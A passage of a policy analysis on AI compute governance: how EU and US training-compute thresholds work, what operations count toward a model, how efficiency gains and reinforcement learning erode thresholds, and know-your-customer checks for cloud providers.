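Capacity is also useful when a developer switches providers. If the laboratory trained its model at three providers in turn, for 30 days each, every provider would count only about 3.5 × 10^25 operations but would see all 40,000 chips in use. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total.

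If the laboratory used all three providers at the same time, each would see about 13,000 chips. That is still far above 12,000,000 TPP, but below a capacity threshold set at the size of a frontier cluster. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) proposes that providers share information about customers close to a threshold. Providers could use a cryptographic method called private set intersection to find out that such a customer was also using a lot of compute elsewhere, without showing each other their full customer lists.

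A high capacity threshold can miss long runs on smaller clusters. The 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second, as Erben and colleagues describe. That is about 101,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in 34 days at 34% utilisation. A cluster half that size would have been exempt, but it could have completed the same run in 68 days. A low threshold catches these runs, but it also covers customers like the retailer.

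### What counts as training one model?

Even a perfect count of a customer's operations would not show which of them to count toward a particular model. For the European Commission's threshold of 10^23 operations, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For its threshold of 10^25, they count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

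Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule for the second threshold, which would count an operation if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The table compares the two approaches.

| Activity | European Commission, 10^25 threshold | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training run | Counts | Counts |
| Developer's own fine-tuning before release | Counts | Counts |
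| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded text | Doesn't count if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Experiments and failed runs that leave only lessons | Don't count | Don't count |
| Testing the model for safety | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Doesn't count | Usually doesn't count |

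Counting synthetic data can push a model over a compute threshold. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on training. It also uses a 150-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth for training, and doesn't publish them. Generating the text takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. The European Commission counts all of this compute, because the developer had to generate everything to select the best part, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model passes the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose leaving the generation out, which keeps the total at 8 × 10^24, below the threshold. They argue that other developers could reuse such data, and that a company that makes its own data should not face a stricter count than one that buys it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act itself names synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

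The two approaches also differ when a developer builds a model from existing ones. If a developer combined ten models that had each taken 10^25 operations, the European Commission would count the total, 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest model, here 10^25, if the ten became parts of a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts at a time. They argue that the combined model mainly draws on abilities the parts already have. They accept that a developer might use this rule to hide compute, and would reconsider it if that happened.

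Reinforcement learning counts under both approaches, but its share of the total depends on whether the count includes the model's practice attempts or only the updates that follow. Erben and colleagues include the attempts because they depend on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each practice move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the updates would have left out 99.8% of the operations. The European Commission's list doesn't include practice attempts, but its general rule for the 10^25 threshold seems to cover them.

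Other kinds of refinement hardly affect the total. AllenAI, a research institute, made Tülu 405B by further training Meta's Llama model. One step, which trained it to favor better answers, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave small steps like this out of detailed tracking if together they made up less than 20% of the total. But they note that such steps can noticeably improve particular abilities, so a regulator might still want to know about them.

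A different rule applies when a company fine-tunes someone else's model. According to a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), the company takes on a developer's duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the start-up in the example had adapted a model that took 10^24 operations to train, it would have used only about 4% of the compute that triggers the rule.

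The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) says the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide how the Commission enforces the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has revised the guidelines since it published them in July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from another law firm, gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but describes the same threshold of 10^23. It also summarizes the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 and mentions no change to the compute thresholds.

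A cloud provider can't apply most of these rules from its own records, because they depend on what the customer did with the results. A failed run looks the same as a successful one until the developer discards the model, and generating synthetic data looks like answering users. Hardware counters can also give too high a figure for the main run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass would add a third to the operations, and the European Commission doesn't require developers to count these repeats.

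The developer therefore has to say which operations belong to which model, and the provider's total can be used to check those figures. If a developer declares more operations than its provider's chips could have performed, it must have used other machines or made a mistake. Most of a developer's research compute goes to work other than final training runs, so declaring far fewer operations than the provider's total is not evidence of cheating.

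## Do training-compute thresholds still pick out the most capable models?

Training-compute thresholds help a regulator only if the models trained with the most compute are also the ones that most need oversight. Legislators assumed this when they wrote thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations into law, and in 2026 it is partly true. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has the highest estimated training compute of any model, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to Our World in Data's charts of Epoch AI's database. That month it also had the top score on Epoch AI's index of general capability, according to *AI software progress*, also by Epoch AI. But in December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the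 frontier, used less than 10^26 operations.

### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds using scaling laws. Researchers have found across many models that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they fail, partly because more people rely on them.

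Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can calculate it from the model's design before training starts, so a rule can apply while there is still time to protect the model from theft. A cloud provider can check it without seeing code or data. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much worse, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model.

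A compute threshold also spares most developers, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, assuming an H100 costs $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. At AWS's price of $5.19 an hour, the 90-day run on 38,000 H100s worked out earlier would cost about $430 million.

Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to serve as a first filter, not a measure of risk, because compute is only loosely linked to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. A developer above the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. EU law already treats large online platforms this way. Those with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they pose to society. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules should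 not depend on compute at all. A small model that screens job applicants can discriminate, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

### The case against

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, she noted that Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023, was outperformed a year later by the much smaller Llama 3 8B. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many.

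Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes what thresholds are for. The laws use them to decide which models to examine more closely, so the developer of a harmless model above the line faces some paperwork and testing, not a ban. They also distinguish better methods from evasion. A developer can't match the same capability with less compute just by choosing to; it has to wait for the field to progress or make the progress itself. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, giving regulators time to adjust.

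The first reply addresses harmless models above the threshold. It helps less with dangerous models below the threshold, because models that the filter excludes also miss the tests that would have revealed the danger. The second reply depends on how fast methods improve. A regulator facing a capable model below the threshold has the same problem whether the developer evaded the rule or simply found a better method.

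### The thresholds in law

These are the main training-compute thresholds in EU and US rules.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
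| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public reports on new models and reports of critical safety incidents. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |
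| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notice to the government of training plans, test results and security measures | Revoked in January 2025 |

All of these duties fall on the developer. None of the four thresholds requires a cloud provider to count a customer's training operations.

The EU threshold is the most flexible of the four. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. This power to designate partly addresses the objection that dangerous models can fall below the threshold, but the Commission first has to find out that such a model exists.

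The state laws depend more heavily on the compute threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and most of its duties concern only those models. Even a developer above the threshold may have no duty to report a particular event. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

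### Which models are above the lines?

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

Any count of models above 10^26 is uncertain because developers now publish few compute figures. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If the same is true of other developers, fewer models may exceed that threshold than outsiders think.

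Anthropic's disclosure matters because the company is a leading developer. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the opening commenter says that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the initial run, and considers the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, since dangerous models might soon come from unmonitored clusters. Vladimir Nesov replies that the statement covers most Claude models, not all, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more. If he is right, the 10^26 threshold brings Anthropic under SB 53 as a company but leaves most of the models it released in 2026 outside the duties for frontier models.

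This also matters to a dispute in Washington over a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says that Anthropic wrote the bill and that it would eventually cover far smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objects that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, which he puts at roughly 10^27, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. His worry about costs for small firms is reasonable, but a model trained with a hundredth of the compute is not necessarily far less capable. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare those firms but also exempt most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

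### How fast better methods erode a threshold

Developers can reach the same capability with less compute by improving their algorithms and training data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how quickly this happens. They used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(operations) + b

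Here k is the benefit of adding compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with 1/e^(Δb/k) of the compute. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

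The estimate of k comes from only three families of four models each. One family gives a yearly factor of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Other estimates also vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 3 for 2012 to 2023 and calculates 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025, counting improvements made after the initial training run. A commenter objected that the high figure depends on models such as Grok 3, which later models could match easily because its developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods.

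The table shows what these rates would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly factor | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

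At the sixfold rate, a developer could train a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra with fewer than 10^26 operations by about the end of 2027, and so stay below California's threshold.

The change would also affect cloud providers that screen customers by size. After two years at the sixfold rate, a 90-day run that needs 38,000 H100s today would need only about 1,100. The retailer in the earlier example rents 2,000 to recommend shoes, so a customer training a model with today's frontier capability could look smaller than the retailer.

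The decline may be slower for small runs, because many improvements work best at large scale. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented example in which a technique saves 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations and 75% in a run of 10^25. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* extrapolates from experiments to large runs and attributes 91% of the efficiency gains to two scale-dependent changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate at every scale and acknowledge that they lack the data to test this. Repeated division by six may therefore exaggerate the fall in the compute needed for a capability.

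So far, developers have used better methods to build stronger models as well as cheaper ones. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. At that pace, the largest run would reach about 4 × 10^27 operations in late 2027. A fixed threshold would still cover that run, but it would miss models that match the leaders of a year or two earlier with less compute. This matters most if those earlier models were already dangerous.

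### Capability that training compute doesn't show

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without a larger initial training run (pretraining). Kaplan's article includes evidence of this, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, presents in a table. The table's figures for four OpenAI models are below.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
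| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Both models have almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, so nearly all of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 must have come from steps after pretraining. GPT-4.5 was a larger model with a clearly lower loss, yet it scored 12 points below o3.

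In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. SB 53 and the AI Act also count later training, but that may not help much if later training adds far more capability than compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the original compute. For example, a model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pretraining and another 10% of later training has a total of 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, but it could perform like a model with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 operations of pretraining alone.

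Distillation has a similar effect. A developer trains a small "student" model on text generated by a stronger "teacher", which gives the student some of the teacher's ability without a training run as large as the teacher's. For example, training a 100-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations. Generating one trillion of those tokens with a 500-billion-parameter teacher adds 10^24. The total of 7 × 10^24 is below every threshold in the table of laws, even if the teacher took 10^27 operations to train. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the compute of the final training run doesn't fully explain what such models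 can do.

Using more compute at inference makes a trained model more capable, so the same model's capability can depend on how much its user is willing to pay. A reasoning model that writes 50,000 tokens before it answers uses about 100 times as much compute as one that writes 500, and often solves harder problems. Training-compute thresholds don't count this inference compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the small reasoning model o1-mini scored 2.16 at its high-effort setting, slightly above GPT-4.5 at 2.09.

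### Moving the threshold

Regulators could lower a threshold as methods improve. The Commission can change the EU figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the AI Act contains no formula for doing so. The paper also notes that Erben and colleagues want to raise the figure to 10^26. In Heim and Koessler's view, better methods favor a lower threshold, while falling chip prices and evidence that the covered models are safe favor a higher one.

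To keep pace with a sixfold yearly gain, a threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to about 4.6 × 10^23 operations in three years. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, a run of that size costs about $320,000, so the rule would no longer exempt small developers.

A relative threshold would follow the frontier instead. It could cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest known run, which at present means a threshold of about 9.4 × 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, few enough for a regulator to examine properly. But it would probably miss most of the 2026 Claude models, just as the 10^26 line does. Developers would also need to know the size of their competitors' largest runs, which is often secret.

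Heim and Koessler also discuss effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations in a training run for the quality of the methods. This would account for efficiency directly, but the regulator would have to know the right multiplier, and Ho and colleagues can only narrow the yearly gain to a factor between 1 and 50.

### Measuring the model instead

Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than training compute does. Heim and Koessler would use them as a second step, after compute has selected the models to test. They work poorly as a first step because a developer can't run them until it has a model, when it is too late to secure the training run. Tests also go out of date. According to Ho and colleagues, most stop separating the best models within months or years, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, finds that the problem is growing. *AI R&D-relevant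 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting unseen text. Developers would cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

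Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it falls when a more efficient method improves pretraining. This advantage has become more important in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This looks much more abrupt than the gradual change Heim and Koessler had expected. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers perplexity much better than compute alone.

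Kaplan agrees that loss is a useful research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. Developers can change a model's loss by changing how they train it or format the test. A limit on loss would also encourage them to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the scores.

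The first problem is serious for a legal trigger. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A threshold on perplexity alone would have treated them as roughly equal. A cloud provider couldn't check the score either, because it would need to run the model on the test text.

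### Measuring the developer instead

A spending threshold covers a company's whole research effort, whether progress comes from one huge training run, many small ones, reinforcement learning or distillation. California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, combines a spending threshold with a compute threshold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year, including salaries, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. These developers could use only a set share of their compute for that research.

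The spending test would exempt the start-ups Sacks is concerned about, even with a compute threshold as low as 10^25. It would also cover a company like Anthropic whose best models might fall below 10^26. But it would miss a small company that copied a frontier model cheaply, and with efficiency improving sixfold a year, such copies could become common within a year or two.

Cloud providers can also see part of a developer's spending, because their invoices show what it paid for chips. But a regulator would need the developer's accounts to learn its salary costs and how much of the rented compute went to research instead of serving users.

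## Which customers should a cloud provider have to identify?

A know-your-customer (KYC) check can rely on a rougher measure of size than a rule on AI models, because wrongly including a company burdens it less. The company only has to prove who it is and who owns it, which a large company has usually done for its bank already, whereas a model rule would make it test its models and publish reports.

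### How banks check their customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) models its scheme on the rules for US banks. A bank has to identify its customers and, if a customer is a company, its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Under one US definition, these include anyone who has substantial control of the company or holds at least 25% of it. The bank then judges how risky each customer is and looks more closely at the riskier ones, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. It then monitors the account and reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury.

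Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules at first, and compliance was low until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people split larger sums over several days or accounts, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, but they expect a cloud scheme to cost far less because it would cover only a few customers.

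### A scheme for computing power

Egan and Heim's scheme would apply to providers with enough advanced chips for frontier training, and to any customer whose total compute passes a threshold. They suggested an initial threshold equal to the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time. The provider would convert the chip-hours on its bills into operations and set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

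In practice, the provider would usually know much earlier, because an order for thousands of chips goes through its sales staff. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, so few would be close to it. A customer could still end up near the threshold, like the retailer in the earlier example, which runs 2,000 H100s all year.

For each customer above the threshold, the provider would record the company's name, legal form, registered office, tax number, directors and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would record names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers. It would check these details against official registers, ask what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would also record each decision to provide or refuse compute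 above the threshold.

Most of this information would stay with the provider, which would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile. Possible signs include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models. The last sign is an odd one, because it fits many record-breaking training runs, including those of well-known American companies. A report would give the government early notice of such a run but would not be a reason to suspect the customer.

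A new unit in the US Commerce Department would run the scheme and regularly review the threshold with industry. More efficient training methods would be a reason to lower it, and better protection against AI misuse a reason to raise it. Egan and Heim give no formula or timetable for these changes.

Microsoft's May 2023 policy paper, *Governing AI*, had already proposed KYC checks, as Egan and Heim note. It also proposed licences for powerful models and for the data centers that run them. A year later, according to Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024), Microsoft asked the government to keep such checks narrow and to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let only verified and approved customers rent enough compute for frontier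 training, so that governments could pause such training.

### From identity to declared use

Heim and colleagues make the identity check one step in the size-first procedure described earlier, because a provider can't tell what a customer is doing with the compute just by knowing who the customer is.

In that procedure, the provider first lists which of its hardware could train a frontier model. Providers tend to specialize in a few types of chips and servers, so the list could be short. A provider that rents out H100s might list only clusters of 20,000 or more on a fast network. The provider then uses labelled examples from real or simulated jobs to set criteria or train a classifier. It may need separate criteria for each kind of cluster.

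All of this can happen before a customer arrives. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example asks for 40,000 H100s. The provider verifies the laboratory's identity and asks how it plans to use the cluster, and may ask again about each large job. The laboratory replies that it will train one model for 90 days. Once the work begins, the provider runs its classifier on the readings and compares the result with the laboratory's reply. If the two disagree or the result is unclear, staff investigate, much as a bank asks a customer to explain an unusual payment.

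The declaration form would have to ask about all training and the size of each model. If the retailer wrote only that it recommends products, its daily retraining would seem to contradict its declaration. A regulator could also penalize a customer for a false declaration, even if the training itself was legal.

Industry groups doubt that cloud providers can tell AI training from other computing. The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring providers to identify foreign customers and report those training certain large models. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), most of whose members are small or medium-sized companies, replied that providers can't know when a customer is training a model, and asked to rely on customers' statements. BSA (2024), which represents software companies including Microsoft and Oracle, also wrote that providers can't tell what large-scale computing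 is being used for.

Later tests have separated training from inference on single servers, so these comments now look too pessimistic about the technology. The comments may still be right about what providers can do today on a cluster of thousands of servers. Even without a classifier, a provider could identify the customer, record its declaration, and compare the declared size of the job with the bill.

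### Three possible triggers

A law could require an identity check for every account, for customers who can use a certain amount of computing power at once, or for customers whose operations add up to a certain total. The table applies these triggers to the start-up with 64 H100s, the retailer and the laboratory, assuming that each keeps its chips running at 34% utilisation. A check counts as needless if the customer is not training a frontier model.

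| Trigger | Start-up | Retailer | Laboratory | Frontier training it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every account | Needless check | Needless check | Check at sign-up | None, if identities are genuine |
| Capacity of 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) | No check | Needless check | Check at reservation | Very little at present |
| Capacity of 20,000 H100s | No check | No check | Check at reservation | Long runs on smaller clusters, or work spread over several providers |
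| 10^25 operations in a year | No check | Needless check after 172 days | Check after 9 days | Work spread over many providers |
| 10^26 operations in a year | No check | No check | Check after 86 days | Runs just below the line, or work spread over several providers |

The Commerce Department's proposal came close to the first trigger. It required identity checks only for foreign customers, but BSA, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition and CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) all point out that a provider can't know who is foreign without checking everyone. The proposal was this broad because it was also meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, and a hacker may need only one cheap server.

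Checking every account may not stop hackers. CCIA, whose members include large cloud companies, cites a presidential advisory committee's warning that such rules could expand the market for stolen identities. CCIA would prefer programs that detect and deter abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) describes work on such a program that a consortium of providers could run. These programs suit hacking because it produces complaints and unusual traffic. They would probably do little to reveal frontier training, which may not harm anyone while it is under way.

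A threshold of 10^26 total operations would single out the laboratory among the three customers, but very late. With warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, the laboratory would trigger the first after 43 days. By then it would have spent more than $200 million at AWS's hourly price, so the provider would certainly know who was paying, though perhaps not who owned the company. A lower threshold would flag the laboratory sooner but would also flag the retailer. Counting operations over 90 days instead of a year would keep the retailer below a threshold of 10^25, but it would still trigger the 50% warning.

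A capacity threshold works better for the identity check because the provider can apply it before the work starts. A threshold of 12 million TPP would make the retailer prove its identity needlessly, but this is a small burden for a company that rents 2,000 accelerators. The provider could require the declaration and closer monitoring only for customers with much larger clusters or a large running total. Egan and Heim suggest a similar division, with light checks for all accounts and thorough ones above their threshold. The light checks would add little to the oversight of frontier training, so a law meant only for that purpose could leave them out.

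### Privacy and trade secrets

Civil-liberties groups object most strongly to the reports that providers would send to the government. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, generally requires the government to obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant before a cloud provider hands over customer records. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) argues that routine reports on foreign customers' AI training would therefore break the law, and BSA agrees. The reports on high-risk customers that Egan and Heim propose would probably face the same problem unless Congress passed a law allowing them.

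BSA suggests that foreign customers report their own compute use to the government once it passes a threshold such as 10^26 operations. The provider would only check that the customer had sent the report. This would keep customer records from the government, but the government would also lose an independent source for checking whether the reported figures are too low.

The Center for Democracy & Technology accepts that record keeping would be legal under the Stored Communications Act, but notes that customers might have to show a passport or green card to prove US status, since foreign visitors can get driver's licenses. Providers would probably keep copies in case of an audit, and if hackers stole those copies, journalists and dissidents would be at risk. The group wants providers to destroy the documents promptly after the check. BSA wants providers to keep customer records for 90 days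 after an account closes, instead of the proposed two years. That may be too short to trace a model released months after training.

Heim and colleagues reply that a scheme for frontier AI would cover a small number of companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's protect people more strictly than they protect companies. This reply answers most of the concern about journalists and dissidents, who don't rent thousands of accelerators. It is less convincing for the companies' directors and owners, because the provider would store their home addresses and dates of birth. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) still lists conflict with privacy rules as an obstacle to KYC for cloud providers.

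Customers' trade secrets would be fairly safe, because the provider could work from chip-hours and network set-ups without seeing code or data. The declaration is more sensitive, because a laboratory that declares a 90-day training run reveals roughly when its next model might be ready, and its provider may be building a competing model. The law could forbid the provider's compliance staff from sharing declarations with its AI division.

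### Cost and lost business

The Commerce Department estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition contrasts this with a 2022 survey of banks, in which a single review took between 31 and 210 days and cost between $500 and $4,500. It also cites a member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a system. Most cloud accounts probably don't need a review as thorough as a bank's, so the true cost per check may lie between the department's estimate and the banks' figures.

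The burden on providers depends heavily on how many chips a customer can rent before a check is required. At AWS's price of $5.19 an hour per H100, a customer who rents eight H100s for a day pays about $1,000, so a bank-style review would cost between half and four and a half times as much as the rental. A customer with 760 H100s pays about $95,000 a day, and even a $4,500 review would add only about 5% to the first day's cost. If checks were required only at 760 H100s, a small provider that never rents that many to one customer would have none to do. A somewhat larger provider might have only a few such customers and could check them by hand instead of rebuilding its sign-up system.

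BSA fears that customers who have to wait for approval will turn to foreign providers, and asks that customers be allowed to use their accounts while they wait. This is reasonable for small accounts, but the laboratory could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations during a three-week wait. Large customers also plan further ahead and have fewer alternatives, because few providers can offer tens of thousands of chips at once.

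Egan and Heim accept that if the US acted alone, some customers might leave and American providers could lose their lead. They want other countries to adopt similar checks, coordinated by a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues add that the US and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that took part. They warn that this could hurt American chipmakers and would work only while the US and its allies led in chip technology. Some governments might also keep their rules light to attract data centers, much as Ireland has attracted companies with low taxes.

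### Harms and developers that the checks don't reach

Some dangerous models need little compute. Egan and Heim mention existing models that could help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks, and concede that their KYC scheme would miss them. Lowering the compute threshold to include such models would burden many harmless customers and give regulators more information than they could use. Egan and Heim therefore sensibly leave these risks to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on dangerous groups.

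People can also misuse a finished model without training anything. Companies that sell access to models over the internet can identify these users through their accounts. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes this from full KYC because the company links requests to an account but does not necessarily investigate who owns the customer. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. A cloud provider would find such misuse harder to spot. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, the provider might notice unusually heavy inference, such as when someone uses a model to search for software weaknesses, but it is uncertain whether this would stand out from ordinary use.

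Identity checks add almost nothing when a company such as Google or Meta supplies compute to its own AI lab. Egan and Heim would consider requiring such companies to monitor their own use and keep the same records as a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues also discuss licensing compute providers and registering sales of advanced chips. A data center license, which Microsoft proposed, has the advantage of applying even if the owner has no outside customers. A regulator could make inspections a condition of the license instead of relying only on the company's records.

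### Customers with several providers

A developer who uses several providers can exceed a threshold in total while staying below it at each one, because no single provider sees all of the developer's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that a customer refused by one provider may be able to go to another.

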